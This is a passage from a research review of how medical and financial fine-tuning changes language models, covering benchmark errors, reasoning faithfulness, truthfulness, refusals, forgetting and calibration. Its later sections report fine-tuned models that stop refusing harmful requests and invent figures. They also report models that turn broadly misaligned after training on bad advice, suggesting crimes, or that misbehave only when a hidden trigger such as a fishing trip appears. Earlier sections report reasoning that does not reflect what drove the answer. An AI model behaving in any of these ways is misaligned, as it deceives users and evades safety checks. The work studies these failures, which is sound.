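Financial answers are often numbers that a program can compute from the source document. This makes large tests easy to build, but the answer keys can contain kinds of errors that medical ones don't. Khaybullina's calculator questions showed rounded inputs, but the stored answers were computed from the unrounded ones, so 643 of the 3,250 answers didn't match the figures shown. In Tong and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 34.5% of the tables in a sample of the training data, where a program had produced the answers. It completed 70.7% in the test set, where experts had checked them. The sets may differ in difficulty, but such a wide gap suggests that many of the unchecked answers are wrong.

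Evaluations should also score arithmetic separately from understanding. Khaybullina's adapted model wrote a correct calculator expression on 82.7% of questions but stated the correct result on only 44%. A bank would connect the model to a calculator, so the higher figure is closer to the accuracy it would get. Few medical exam questions depend this much on arithmetic.

Financial facts go out of date faster than most medical ones. A company's revenue figure is out of date after three months, and a restatement can change last year's figure too, whereas the treatment for a bladder infection changes slowly. Training on old filings can therefore teach a model numbers that are now wrong, and a model may score well on a test built from old filings because it remembers them. He and colleagues avoided this by using only documents from after their models' training data ended. Medical benchmarks can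 often go years without an update, though their questions leak into training data.

Finance also seems to have nothing comparable to Jeong and colleagues' audit of medical models. The study of quarterly reports compares five pairs of adapted and base models, one with a slightly wrong base. Kim and colleagues adapted four base models, and most of the other studies have three pairs or fewer. Some of the strongest claims come from tests that the adapted model's developers wrote. Okochi and colleagues' results for two Japanese financial models are among the better controlled. Those models gained 0.7 and 5.6 points when both the adapted and base models could reason, far less than the 36 points in *FinLoRA*.

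## Does adaptation change how a model reasons?

Adaptation can make a model's reasoning worse even while its accuracy rises. In tests on small models, supervised fine-tuning put more correct medical facts into the reasoning but also led to steps that were padded, repetitive or missing. It is unclear how common this is, because few studies compare a model's reasoning before and after adaptation, and most of those use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

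Four separate things can change, and a model can improve on one while slipping on another:

- the length and form of the written reasoning, including whether there is any
- whether the individual steps are right
- whether the answer depends on the reasoning or would have been the same without it
- whether the reasoning takes in the facts of the case, such as the patient's age

A doctor who checks a model's answer by reading its reasoning assumes that the steps are correct, that they led to the answer and that they are about this patient, but measuring the accuracy of the model's answers doesn't test any of these assumptions.

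### When the reasoning disappears

Many newer models write their reasoning in a separate block before they answer. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, tested whether models still do this after fine-tuning. They used LoRA to train four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose sample answers included an explanation but no separate reasoning block. Twenty times during training, they checked whether each reply had a complete, empty or cut-off reasoning block, or none.

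The share of replies with complete reasoning fell quickly. In several settings, accuracy stayed high on the replies that still included it, so the models could still reason but did so less often. However, they may have kept reasoning mainly on easier questions, which would inflate that accuracy. Someone who looked only at final answers could have missed the decline.

If every training example leaves the reasoning block empty, the model learns to leave it empty too. Twist and colleagues restored much of the reasoning by masking the empty block, which means leaving it out of the error that training tries to reduce. Most medical and financial question sets also lack written reasoning, so training on them could have the same effect, as it may have with Le and colleagues' Qwen2.5 14B.

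Fine-tuning can also leave a model writing out steps that contain little reasoning. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example from Llama 3 8B. The question describes a man who wears contact lenses and has a painful eye and blurred vision, and it refers to a photograph that the model can't see. Before fine-tuning, the model claimed that the photograph showed an ulcer typical of herpes simplex, then picked the option for herpes zoster, a different infection. After fine-tuning, it repeated in step after step that the pain or the blurred vision was a serious condition needing immediate attention. The fine-tuned version is clearly worse, but the original was also unsound, because it invented its evidence and its answer contradicted its reasoning.

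### Are the steps right?

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) has the most direct before-and-after comparison in medicine. It trains Qwen2.5 7B on about 40,000 medical questions from the collection behind HuatuoGPT-o1, using either supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning or reinforcement learning, and then scores the reasoning in two ways.

The knowledge index is the share of steps whose medical content is correct. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into steps, looks up each claim in medical textbooks and judges whether it matches them.

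Information gain measures how much each step helps. After every step, an untrained copy of Qwen2.5 7B reads the question and the reasoning so far, and the researchers record its perplexity on the correct answer. Perplexity is a measure of surprise that equals 1 when a model is certain and rises as it becomes less sure. If PPL₀ is the perplexity before any reasoning and PPLₜ the perplexity after all t steps, then

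information gain = [(PPL₀ − PPL₁) + (PPL₁ − PPL₂) + … + (PPLₜ₋₁ − PPLₜ)] / t = (PPL₀ − PPLₜ) / t

| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Knowledge index | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.7% | 0.39 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 63.4% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 60.2% | 0.42 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the facts in the model's reasoning more accurate but each step less useful, while reinforcement learning improved both. Reinforcement learning also raised accuracy, although the paper gives conflicting figures for the size of the gain. Because reinforcement learning supplies little new medical knowledge, the paper suggests that it teaches the model to avoid lines of reasoning that contain errors. In one example, about a patient who lost hearing after chemotherapy, the model with only supervised fine-tuning blames carboplatin and gives the wrong mechanism, while the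 version that also had reinforcement learning correctly names cisplatin.

The drop in information gain is less alarming than it looks. The metric depends only on the total reduction in perplexity and the number of steps. A model that cuts perplexity by 1.95 in five steps scores 0.39, and one that makes the same cut in nine steps scores 0.22. The fine-tuned model may therefore just be wordier, which fits the paper's observation that it adds redundant steps. The 0.22 also matches the average of only three of the five medical question sets, and the average over all five is 2.35. The base model is also used to measure perplexity, so it may assign lower perplexity to its own wording.

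Finance suits this kind of check better, because a program can compute the correct result of every step. Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025), in *FINCHAIN*, wrote 290 question templates on 58 topics, such as compound interest. Each template is a short program that fills in new numbers and calculates every intermediate result, so a model can't have memorised the answers. They used 2,900 questions and scored the replies as follows:

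1. Measure how similar each of the model's steps is in meaning to each reference step, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Set the similarity to zero unless the two steps' results agree to within 5%.
3. Line up the two sequences in order, allowing for extra or merged steps, and compute an overall alignment score.
4. Add 90% of the alignment score to 10% of a score for the final answer, which is 1 if it is within 5% of the correct one and 0 otherwise.

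The 5% margin allows some real mistakes. On $1,000 at 5% a year for two years, compound interest is $102.50 and simple interest is $100, so a model that used the wrong formula would pass.

| Model | Step score | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (general) | 60.4 | 65.4% |
| Fin-R1 7B (built on Qwen2.5 7B) | 58.1 | 52.8% |
| DianJin-R1 7B (built on Qwen2.5 7B) | 52.0 | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (general) | 54.0 | 32.7% |
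| Finance-LLaMA 8B | 41.4 | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (general) | 65.3 | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (general, always reasons) | 51.2 | 29.0% |

According to the abstract, adapted models substantially narrow the gap to the largest models. But Fin-R1, the best of the five financial models on the step score, did worse than its base model on both measures, and DianJin-R1 did much worse.

Some of that loss may come from the test. DeepSeek-R1 is a strong reasoning model, yet it gets only 29% right where DeepSeek-V3.1 gets 84%. Probably either its long reasoning hit the 4,096-token limit or the program that looks for "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on failed to parse it. Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 also reason at length before answering, so they may have lost points in the same way.

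Xie and colleagues' step score measures whether a model's reasoning steps are correct. They call it a measure of faithfulness, but a model can write correct steps that did not affect its answer.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers change the reasoning and see what happens to the answer. Lobo and colleagues cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps, replaced the later steps with filler dots, or reworded the later steps without changing their meaning. If the answer stays the same after a cut or with filler, the missing steps probably didn't matter, but if it changes after rewording, it depended on something other than the logic.

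They ran these tests on Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before and after fine-tuning, using two medical question sets, one of everyday reasoning and one of school mathematics. Only the mathematics training examples included written reasoning. After fine-tuning on MedQA, Llama's answers generally depended less on its reasoning, and changing the LoRA rank made little difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hardly changed, but GPT-4's answers to the medical questions already depended little on its reasoning before fine-tuning, since it usually gave the same answer with only a quarter of that reasoning.

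*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study by Afolabi and colleagues, who removed individual steps from medical reasoning and found that only about one in ten affected the answer. Removing a step improved the prediction about as often as it harmed it. But when two steps carry the same information, removing either one alone may not change the answer, so the share of steps that contribute is probably higher than one in ten.

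Faithfulness tests are unreliable. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) applied six kinds of faithfulness detector to about 15,000 pieces of reasoning, mostly from mathematics and general knowledge tasks, and found that more than 80% of the instability in the verdicts came from random variation between runs. It also proved that a test that only measures how answers respond to edits can't distinguish a model that uses its reasoning from one that produces it as a by-product, if both respond to every edit in the same way. Anyone comparing an adapted model with its base should therefore repeat the test several times and be cautious about small differences.

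Developers can train models directly for faithful reasoning, but this may lower accuracy. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning made reasoning more faithful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but lowered accuracy by about 20%.

### A perturbation audit of medical reasoning

The broadest evidence on medical models comes from Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They generated about 364,000 outputs from 14 models: five general, four medical, two trained to reason at length, and three closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They used 200 questions each from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU.

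The study tested 30 kinds of edit, 17 to the model's reasoning and 13 to the question. The edits to the reasoning cut it short, deleted a step, changed a number, added an irrelevant sentence, swapped steps or reworded it, and the model then continued from the altered text. The edits to the question removed a sentence, changed the patient's age or sex, added an irrelevant fact, negated a finding ("reports" became "does not report"), reversed the severity ("mild" became "severe") or changed a time phrase, and the model then answered the new question from scratch.

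Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose acetazolamide when asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic", which made the question about a different disease. The model began its new reasoning with "Mountain sickness, also known as acute mountain sickness", discussed the acute form and chose acetazolamide again.

Xu and colleagues count this as decoupling, and their main measure is how often it happens:

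chain-decoupling rate = edits after which the reasoning doesn't mention the new fact and the answer stays the same / all edits to age, sex, negation or severity

The rate averaged 72.9% over the 11 models with stored reasoning. Only the answers were stored for the three closed models. The new fact appeared in the reasoning after just 10.5% of edits.

Two further tests supported the same conclusion. Corrupting the reasoning produced a median change in accuracy of about zero across the 14 models, and 11 stayed within 1.6 points of their original score. Asking for chain of thought instead of a direct answer didn't help either, with a median change of −0.4 points across the nine general and medical models.

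### What the adapted models did

The table shows what happened after the edits to age, sex, negation and severity, as percentages of 965 edits per model.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Mentions the new fact | No mention, same answer (chain-decoupling rate) | No mention, different answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (general) | 51 | 16.5 | 71.9 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B (general) | 67 | 16.5 | 75.2 | 8.3 |
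| Med42 8B (medical) | 66 | 16.5 | 68.1 | 15.4 |
| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 38 | 0.0 | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B (medical) | 50 | 2.8 | 88.9 | 8.3 |
| Meditron 7B (medical) | 24 | 21.9 | 25.6 | 52.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B (medical, reasoning) | 55 | 4.3 | 79.5 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B (reasoning) | 60 | 13.4 | 50.9 | 35.8 |

BioMistral and OpenBioLLM wrote about 21 words of reasoning on average, compared with about 160 for the whole group. In so few words they could hardly mention anything, so their very high rates mostly reflect how little they wrote. Excluding these two models lowers the average rate to 68.5%.

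Meditron has the lowest chain-decoupling rate, but a low rate is a good sign only in a model that also answers well. Meditron's accuracy is about what guessing would give, its reasoning departs from the requested step-by-step format, and its answer changed for no stated reason more than half the time.

Med42 was the most accurate of the four medical models, ten points above the average of the general models with 7 to 9 billion weights. But it was hardly better than they were at telling important edits from trivial ones. Xu and colleagues measure this with a score that rises when a model changes its answers after important edits and falls when it changes them after trivial ones. A model that can't tell the two apart scores 0.5. Med42 scored 0.53, and the general models averaged 0.52.

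HuatuoGPT-o1 and the DeepSeek model (a Llama model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1) wrote much longer reasoning. Yet on 93% of questions, each still gave its original answer after at least one cut to its reasoning. The DeepSeek model was more likely than most to mention a new fact and change its answer because of it, but did so after only 7.5% of edits.

These comparisons don't show what the adaptation did, because most of the medical models started from older versions of Mistral and Llama than the ones in the audit. The medical models also had a different prompt, with an instruction to reason as a board-certified physician.

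HuatuoGPT-o1 and its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, come closest to a matched pair, but the result of comparing them depends on the scoring method. When Xu and colleagues used a program to look for the new words in the reasoning, HuatuoGPT-o1 was more decoupled than Llama (79.5% against 71.9%). When they used a judge model to decide whether the reasoning used the new fact in any wording, HuatuoGPT-o1 was less decoupled (70.9% against 77.7%). The evidence therefore doesn't show whether medical reasoning training increased or reduced decoupling.

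### Is the reasoning really decorative?

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Acetazolamide, for instance, also treats chronic mountain sickness. The stricter clinician called 38% of the questions ambiguous and thought 27% no longer made clinical sense. A perfect doctor would therefore usually have kept the original answer. This undermines the sensitivity score most of all, because that doctor would also score near 0.5, so Med42's flat score isn't evidence that it ignores the patient.

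The chain-decoupling rate avoids part of this problem because it also measures whether the reasoning mentions the new fact. But good reasoning needn't mention every fact, and a doctor explaining why a drug is right might never bring up the patient's age. By a rough count, about 60% of the edits changed age or sex, since negations and severity words could be edited in only 10% and 14% of questions. The judge model accepted any wording and still gave an average rate of 74.3%, which partly answers this objection. Neither method can detect a fact that the model took into account but didn't mention.

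The corruption test is weaker than its result suggests because the question stayed intact, so the model could solve it again without using the damaged reasoning. Many edits also left the conclusion in place. In the mountain sickness example, the original reasoning contains the sentence "Acetazolamide is the correct answer", and deleting or swapping earlier steps doesn't remove it. The edit that changes a number can pick any number in the text, including the 2 in "Step 2".

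Accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change. Cutting the reasoning short changed between 11% and 30% of the general models' answers, but changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right seem to have roughly cancelled out. Chain of thought had a median effect close to zero, but it lowered accuracy by 12.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 10.7 for Qwen2.5 7B, so it must have affected those models' answers.

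So "decorative" is too strong for some of these models, even in Xu and colleagues' limited sense that the reasoning doesn't cause the answer. They separate this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did cause the answer, and they don't claim to have shown unfaithfulness. Decorative reasoning can still be useful because a reader can check whether it supports the answer, much as a doctor might recognise a disease at once and explain the diagnosis afterwards.

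Trusting the reasoning as a record of what the model considered is dangerous. The clinicians also reviewed 75 cases in which an edit had changed a model's answer, and both judged the change in answer harmful in 10. In one, a model reclassified a patient who appeared to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from urgent to non-urgent after the patient's age or sex was changed.

How much reasoning matters also depends on the task. Lobo and colleagues found that answers generally depended more on the reasoning in school mathematics than in medicine. Many medical exam questions test recall, for which written reasoning is less useful than it is for calculation. Longer reasoning helped in Japanese finance, where Okochi and colleagues forced it by inserting the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped, though sometimes the model just repeated its answer.

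### Using the evidence in finance

No financial study matches the medical audit, but *Domaino1s* (Chu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with its adapted version. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning about share prices, written by GPT-4o, and added a search that rewrites uncertain steps. Both versions predicted from several days of tweets whether a share would rise or fall. Accuracy went from 51.2% to 52.0%, barely better than a coin toss. GPT-4o's rating of the explanations went from 6.28 to 6.36 out of 7, but GPT-4o may well favour reasoning in its own style, and it gave high ratings to some wrong answers because their logic was clear.

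Chu and colleagues then varied the mix of good and bad news. When only 10% of the tweets were positive, an older financial model, Finance-Llama-3, predicted a rise 1.8% of the time, and the new model did so 17.3% of the time. When 90% were positive, they predicted a rise 100% and 88.2% of the time. Chu and colleagues conclude that their model weighs the minority evidence, while the older one just follows the majority. But a model that relied less on the tweets would also give more mixed predictions. Both models were right about half the time under every mix, so their accuracy doesn't show whether the new model weighs the evidence carefully or just makes noisier predictions. The test also didn't include the base model.

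### What changes inside the network

Researchers can also compare the weights. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, define a tuning vector as the difference between a model's weights after and before training:

tuning vector = fine-tuned weights − pretrained weights

Three medical models, Llama3-Aloe, Qwen2.5-Aloe and MediPhi, activated almost the same internal units as their pretrained versions when reading medical articles, and their weights were also very similar. Medical training therefore seems to change a model's internal workings only slightly.

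The researchers tested the effect of the adjustment by subtracting it from each medical model's weights. By their definition, this restores the pretrained weights, so the test amounts to comparing each medical model with the model it started from.

| Model | Average accuracy on ten medical tests, without → with the tuning vector | Puts its thoughts between the requested markers, without → with |
|---|---|---|
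| Llama3-Aloe 8B | 25.3% → 72.4% | 0% → 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe 7B | 74.4% → 80.2% | 18.5% → 0.6% |
| MediPhi | 78.9% → 79.3% | 62.0% → 39.5% |

The pretrained Llama and Qwen models had no instruction training, so their tuning vectors combine the effects of learning medicine and learning to follow instructions. MediPhi started from a model that already followed instructions, and it gained half a point. The form of the reasoning changed in all three models. Llama3-Aloe learned to mark off its thoughts as the prompt asked, while the other two did so less often than before.

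Tanwar and colleagues also looked for where training adds something new. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. They measured how much of each weight change lies along directions that the pretrained weights already use. In attention layers, the share was 75% to 99%. In two of the three feed-forward matrices, it was only 20% to 28% for the two Aloe models, and they conclude that training mainly adds new knowledge there.

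The shape of the matrices may explain much of that result. In Llama 3 8B, these two matrices have 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, so the pretrained weights can use at most 4,096 of 14,336 possible directions, or 29%. A random change would therefore score about 29%, and Llama3-Aloe scored 28%. The same calculation for Qwen2.5 7B gives 19%, and Qwen2.5-Aloe scored 20% and 21%. We would expect low overlap in these matrices even if the training had taught the model no medicine.

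## What does adaptation do to truthfulness, safety and general ability?

Adaptation can raise a model's scores in the target field while making it worse at things the field's benchmarks don't test. In recent studies, fine-tuning made some small models less truthful, less likely to refuse harmful requests or weaker at general questions. The size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depended on the base model.

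### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, has 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. In one version of the test, each question comes with several true and several false answers, and the score depends on the probabilities the model gives them:

score = probability of the true answers / (probability of the true answers + probability of the false answers)

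Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, ran this test on three small chat models before and after fine-tuning them with QLoRA on health, law or finance. The health data were 9,502 questions from MedQA and PubMedQA, and the finance data were 15,000 examples, a mix of financial questions and sentences labelled by sentiment. Paramkusham trained every version three times with different seeds and averaged the scores.

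| Model | Before | After health | After law | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.531 | 0.462 | 0.523 | 0.475 |
| TinyLlama 1B | 0.374 | 0.367 | 0.370 | 0.355 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.434 | 0.408 | 0.456 | 0.456 |

Paramkusham also repeated all the training on data with misleading sentences and shuffled or wrong labels, which changed the scores by at most 0.01. Across both sets of runs, Gemma's score fell by 0.056 to 0.069 (10% to 13%) after health and finance training. TinyLlama's score hardly changed. Llama's fell by about 0.02 after health training and rose by about 0.02 after law and finance training.

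The average change is −0.047 for Gemma, −0.010 for TinyLlama and +0.006 for Llama. The average over all 18 settings is −0.017, which understates Gemma's serious loss and is of almost no use to someone about to deploy the Gemma version.

Gemma's losses are also too large to be explained by differences between seeds, since the standard deviation between seeds never exceeded 0.013. Llama's gains are less certain, and Paramkusham ran no significance tests. All three models are much smaller than the medical models a hospital would probably choose, so the exact numbers may not hold for those larger models.

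A model can also be untruthful about a document it has been given. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares a base model with a version fine-tuned on financial text, using an automatic quality score that heavily penalises unsupported numbers. It reports that fine-tuning raised the score from 3.8 to 4.9 for extracting key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for extracting risk factors. The score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6 because the fine-tuned model tended to write a typical financial story, with invented figures, instead of condensing the report. Similarly, Dorfner and colleagues found that some medical models hallucinate more than their base models.

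### Refusing harmful requests

Paramkusham also sent each model 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and counted the replies that contained no refusal phrase such as "I cannot". Gemma failed to refuse 1.5% of the requests before adaptation, 11.8% after health training and 4.3% after finance training. Llama failed to refuse 8.5% before adaptation, 13.3% after health training and 11.2% after finance training. TinyLlama refused none of the requests before adaptation, so its refusal rate could not fall.

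An earlier version of the study wrongly reported that legal training raised Llama's failures from 13% to 70%. The scoring program searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed refusals that the fine-tuned model wrote with a curly one. After Paramkusham corrected the program, the figure after legal training was 10.2%. The corrected count is still crude, because a useless or off-topic reply also counts as a failure to refuse.

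Fine-tuning a model on harmless questions can make it less likely to refuse harmful ones, because every training example shows it answering. Earlier research that Paramkusham cites found that a chat model's safety training often affects mainly the first few words of its reply, so a small change to how replies begin can undo much of that training. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on MedQA reduced the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B to between 62% and 67%.

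Adding safety data doesn't necessarily make an adapted model safer. When Paramkusham mixed general "safety" conversations into the health data, Gemma's failure rate rose by another 45 percentage points. With the finance data, three runs that differed only in their random seed had failure rates of 2%, 15% and 69.5%. Most of the safety conversations show an assistant being helpful and few show it refusing, and training Gemma on them alone raised its failure rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. A developer who wants to preserve refusals probably needs to include examples of them in the training data.

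The evidence on released medical models is mixed. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test that tries to draw out unsafe medical answers over several turns of conversation, found that two medical models scored lower on safety than their base models. II-Medical 8B scored 4.50 against 5.60 for Qwen3 8B, and the 32B version scored 4.85 against 6.40 for its base. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Medical training therefore doesn't always make a model less safe, but developers can't assume it will preserve safety.

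### What the model forgets

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Training only penalizes errors on the new examples, so it can damage skills that those examples don't exercise. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off directly in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B on the training questions of FinQA or MedMCQA, then tested it on the same benchmark and three general ones: MMLU, HellaSwag (everyday common sense) and ARC (school science).

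| Version of Qwen3 1.7B | FinQA | General tests | MedMCQA | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.2 | 57.8 | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.5 | 50.4 | 75.8 | 51.7 |
| Fine-tuning with self-distillation | 59.5 | 55.2 | 74.2 | 56.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised scores by 27 points on FinQA and 13 on MedMCQA, but lowered them by 6 to 7 points on the general tests. The untouched base model's general score differs between the two halves of the table, though it should be the same, and it was 59.3 in a third experiment, on law. Differences of about a point between the methods may therefore be noise, but the general losses are much larger than that.

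Self-distillation uses the model's own earlier behaviour to limit the damage. Li and colleagues' version has two stages:

1. Make a copy of the base model and fine-tune it into a teacher for the field. Give extra weight to the words that the base model found unlikely, and add a penalty when the teacher's predictions move far from the base model's.
2. Let a second copy, the student, write its own answers. At each word, train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next one.

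This recovered about 5 of the lost points but lowered the score on the target test by about 2 points. It took 1.7 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning.

A model can even lose skills in the field it is being trained for. Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, fine-tuned general models on a large collection of financial reasoning examples and tested them on 778 financial questions covering analyst exams, trading, derivatives and FinQA. These are the accuracies in percent:

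| Base model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 75.2 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.5 | 73.5 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 84.2 | not reported | 85.2 |

Their form of self-distillation is simpler. A frozen copy of the starting model acts as the teacher, and training minimises

loss = 0.2 × error on the reference answer + 0.8 × distance from the frozen model's predictions

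The second term penalises every departure from the original model, so training changes the model's behaviour mostly where the reference answers strongly favour a change.

They also tried merging, which blends the original and fine-tuned weights, as Doll and colleagues did for their German medical models. A half-and-half merge of Qwen3.5 4B scored 76.1%, which was 0.9 points above the original and 3.0 points above the fine-tuned model used in the merge. That fine-tuned model scored 73.1% and is a different version from the one in the table, which scored 72.0%. Merging takes almost no effort to try, but the 0.9-point lead over the original amounts to only seven questions.

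Hayrapetyan and colleagues give no confidence intervals. On 778 questions, a 3.2-point loss is statistically significant only if the two models disagree on fewer than about a fifth of the questions. The loss is more likely to be real because it appeared in both model families. It is less clear that the models forgot facts, because they may instead have learned a worse way of reasoning from their training examples, which other models wrote.

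Adaptation doesn't always reduce a model's general ability. In *Less Data Approximates More*, Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B on just 100 worked financial solutions. Its MMLU accuracy rose from 44.9% to 49.4%, though its score on one of two financial tests fell from 9.2% to 7.6%.

Continued pretraining may do less harm to general ability. Ponnock (2025), in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, trained two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion weights, on 400 million tokens from American companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). During training, Ponnock measured the loss, the average error in predicting the next word, on held-out filings and held-out Wikipedia text. The loss on filings fell steadily, with most of the drop in the first 200 million tokens. The loss on Wikipedia text changed by only about 0.01, which is within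 the noise.

Ponnock concludes that forgetting was minimal. This seems right for plain prose, but predicting Wikipedia text doesn't test whether a model still follows instructions, refuses harmful requests or solves problems. Ponnock also ran no financial tasks, so the study doesn't show how much useful skill the models gained. And because training used a very low learning rate and a single pass through the data, the study doesn't show whether heavier training would have done more harm.

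### Wrong advice in the training data

A model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow subject sometimes starts giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. This is called emergent misalignment, and researchers first found it in models trained to write insecure code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health and personal finance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and asked the copies 44 questions, most of them unrelated to the training. A judge model counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

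Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced misaligned models, while training on the correct sets did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice from the OpenAI study. About 45% of the model's answers to the same 44 questions were then misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, fewer than 300, gave a similar rate, but 1% was too few. These subsets contained only bad advice, so the results don't show what share of a mixed dataset would have to be bad advice to have the same effect.

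Mixing ordinary chat into the training data mostly suppresses broad misalignment. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to do dangerous sports. Half of each training set was ordinary chat. Five of the six resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to ten unrelated questions. The exception, Qwen3 8B trained on the financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18% of the time (± 8 points). Karvonen and colleagues credit the chat data because earlier work had found broad misalignment after training on the same bad advice.

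Wang and colleagues found that a smaller share of bad data was enough to cause misalignment. When they mixed subtly wrong health answers with correct ones, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong. They suggest that misalignment is easy to repair. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers of a model they had trained on insecure code, and a similar number of correct health answers worked nearly as well.

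But the misalignment may only be hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which involved fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the question mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on insecure code also kept misbehaving on code-like prompts after further training on 10,000 examples of good chat. None of these studies tested medical models for this hidden misalignment, but the results suggest that a medical model trained on some wrong drug advice could pass a general safety test and fail when a question looks medical.

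The wrong answers in all these experiments were deliberate. Models trained on correct health and financial advice stayed aligned, so the experiments provide no evidence that ordinary medical or financial adaptation makes a model malicious. They are still a good reason to check adaptation data for errors, especially because other models write so much of it. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize data used near the end of training, and a hospital's or bank's fine-tuning is usually the last stage.

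Software can do part of the checking. Paulo and colleagues tested a safety classifier on an equal mixture of good and bad advice, and it separated the two almost perfectly. This was an easy case because the bad answers were meant to be harmful. It may take a pharmacist to spot a dose that is ten times too high in an otherwise sensible answer. Wang and colleagues found an early warning inside the model, using a tool that separates its internal activity into many recognisable features. One feature linked to toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the health answers were wrong, before the model gave any misaligned answers.

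### Does the model's confidence match its accuracy?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. This matters in a clinic, where staff may check only the answers with low confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error:

1. Record the model's confidence in each answer, either from the probability it gives the chosen option or by asking it for a number.
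2. Sort the answers into groups with similar confidence.
3. In each group, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy.
4. Average the gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers.

The best medical evidence comes from *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, which compares UltraMedical with its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. UltraMedical scored lower on both jargon tests, by 2 points at choosing the right definition of a term and by almost 6 at deciding whether a word in a patient's record is jargon. It was also more overconfident, and its most confident answers were less accurate than the base model's.

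On the jargon decisions, UltraMedical was wrong on 368 questions that Llama got right, and in 367 of them it called an ordinary word jargon. Llama was wrong on 197 that UltraMedical got right. When UltraMedical erred, its average lead for the wrong answer corresponded to about 95% confidence, compared with 84% for Llama. Yet UltraMedical beat Llama on Ren and colleagues' hospital records, so the same training can improve clinical decisions and worsen calibration.

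Other comparisons disagree, and none of them uses matched pairs. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found an average calibration error of 44.3% for a medical version of LLaVA and 27.7% for the general model Molmo. It suggests that medical fine-tuning may be the cause, but the two models come from different families. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) found that medical models were better calibrated than general ones on medical facts, although Meditron 7B was overconfident in the middle of the range.

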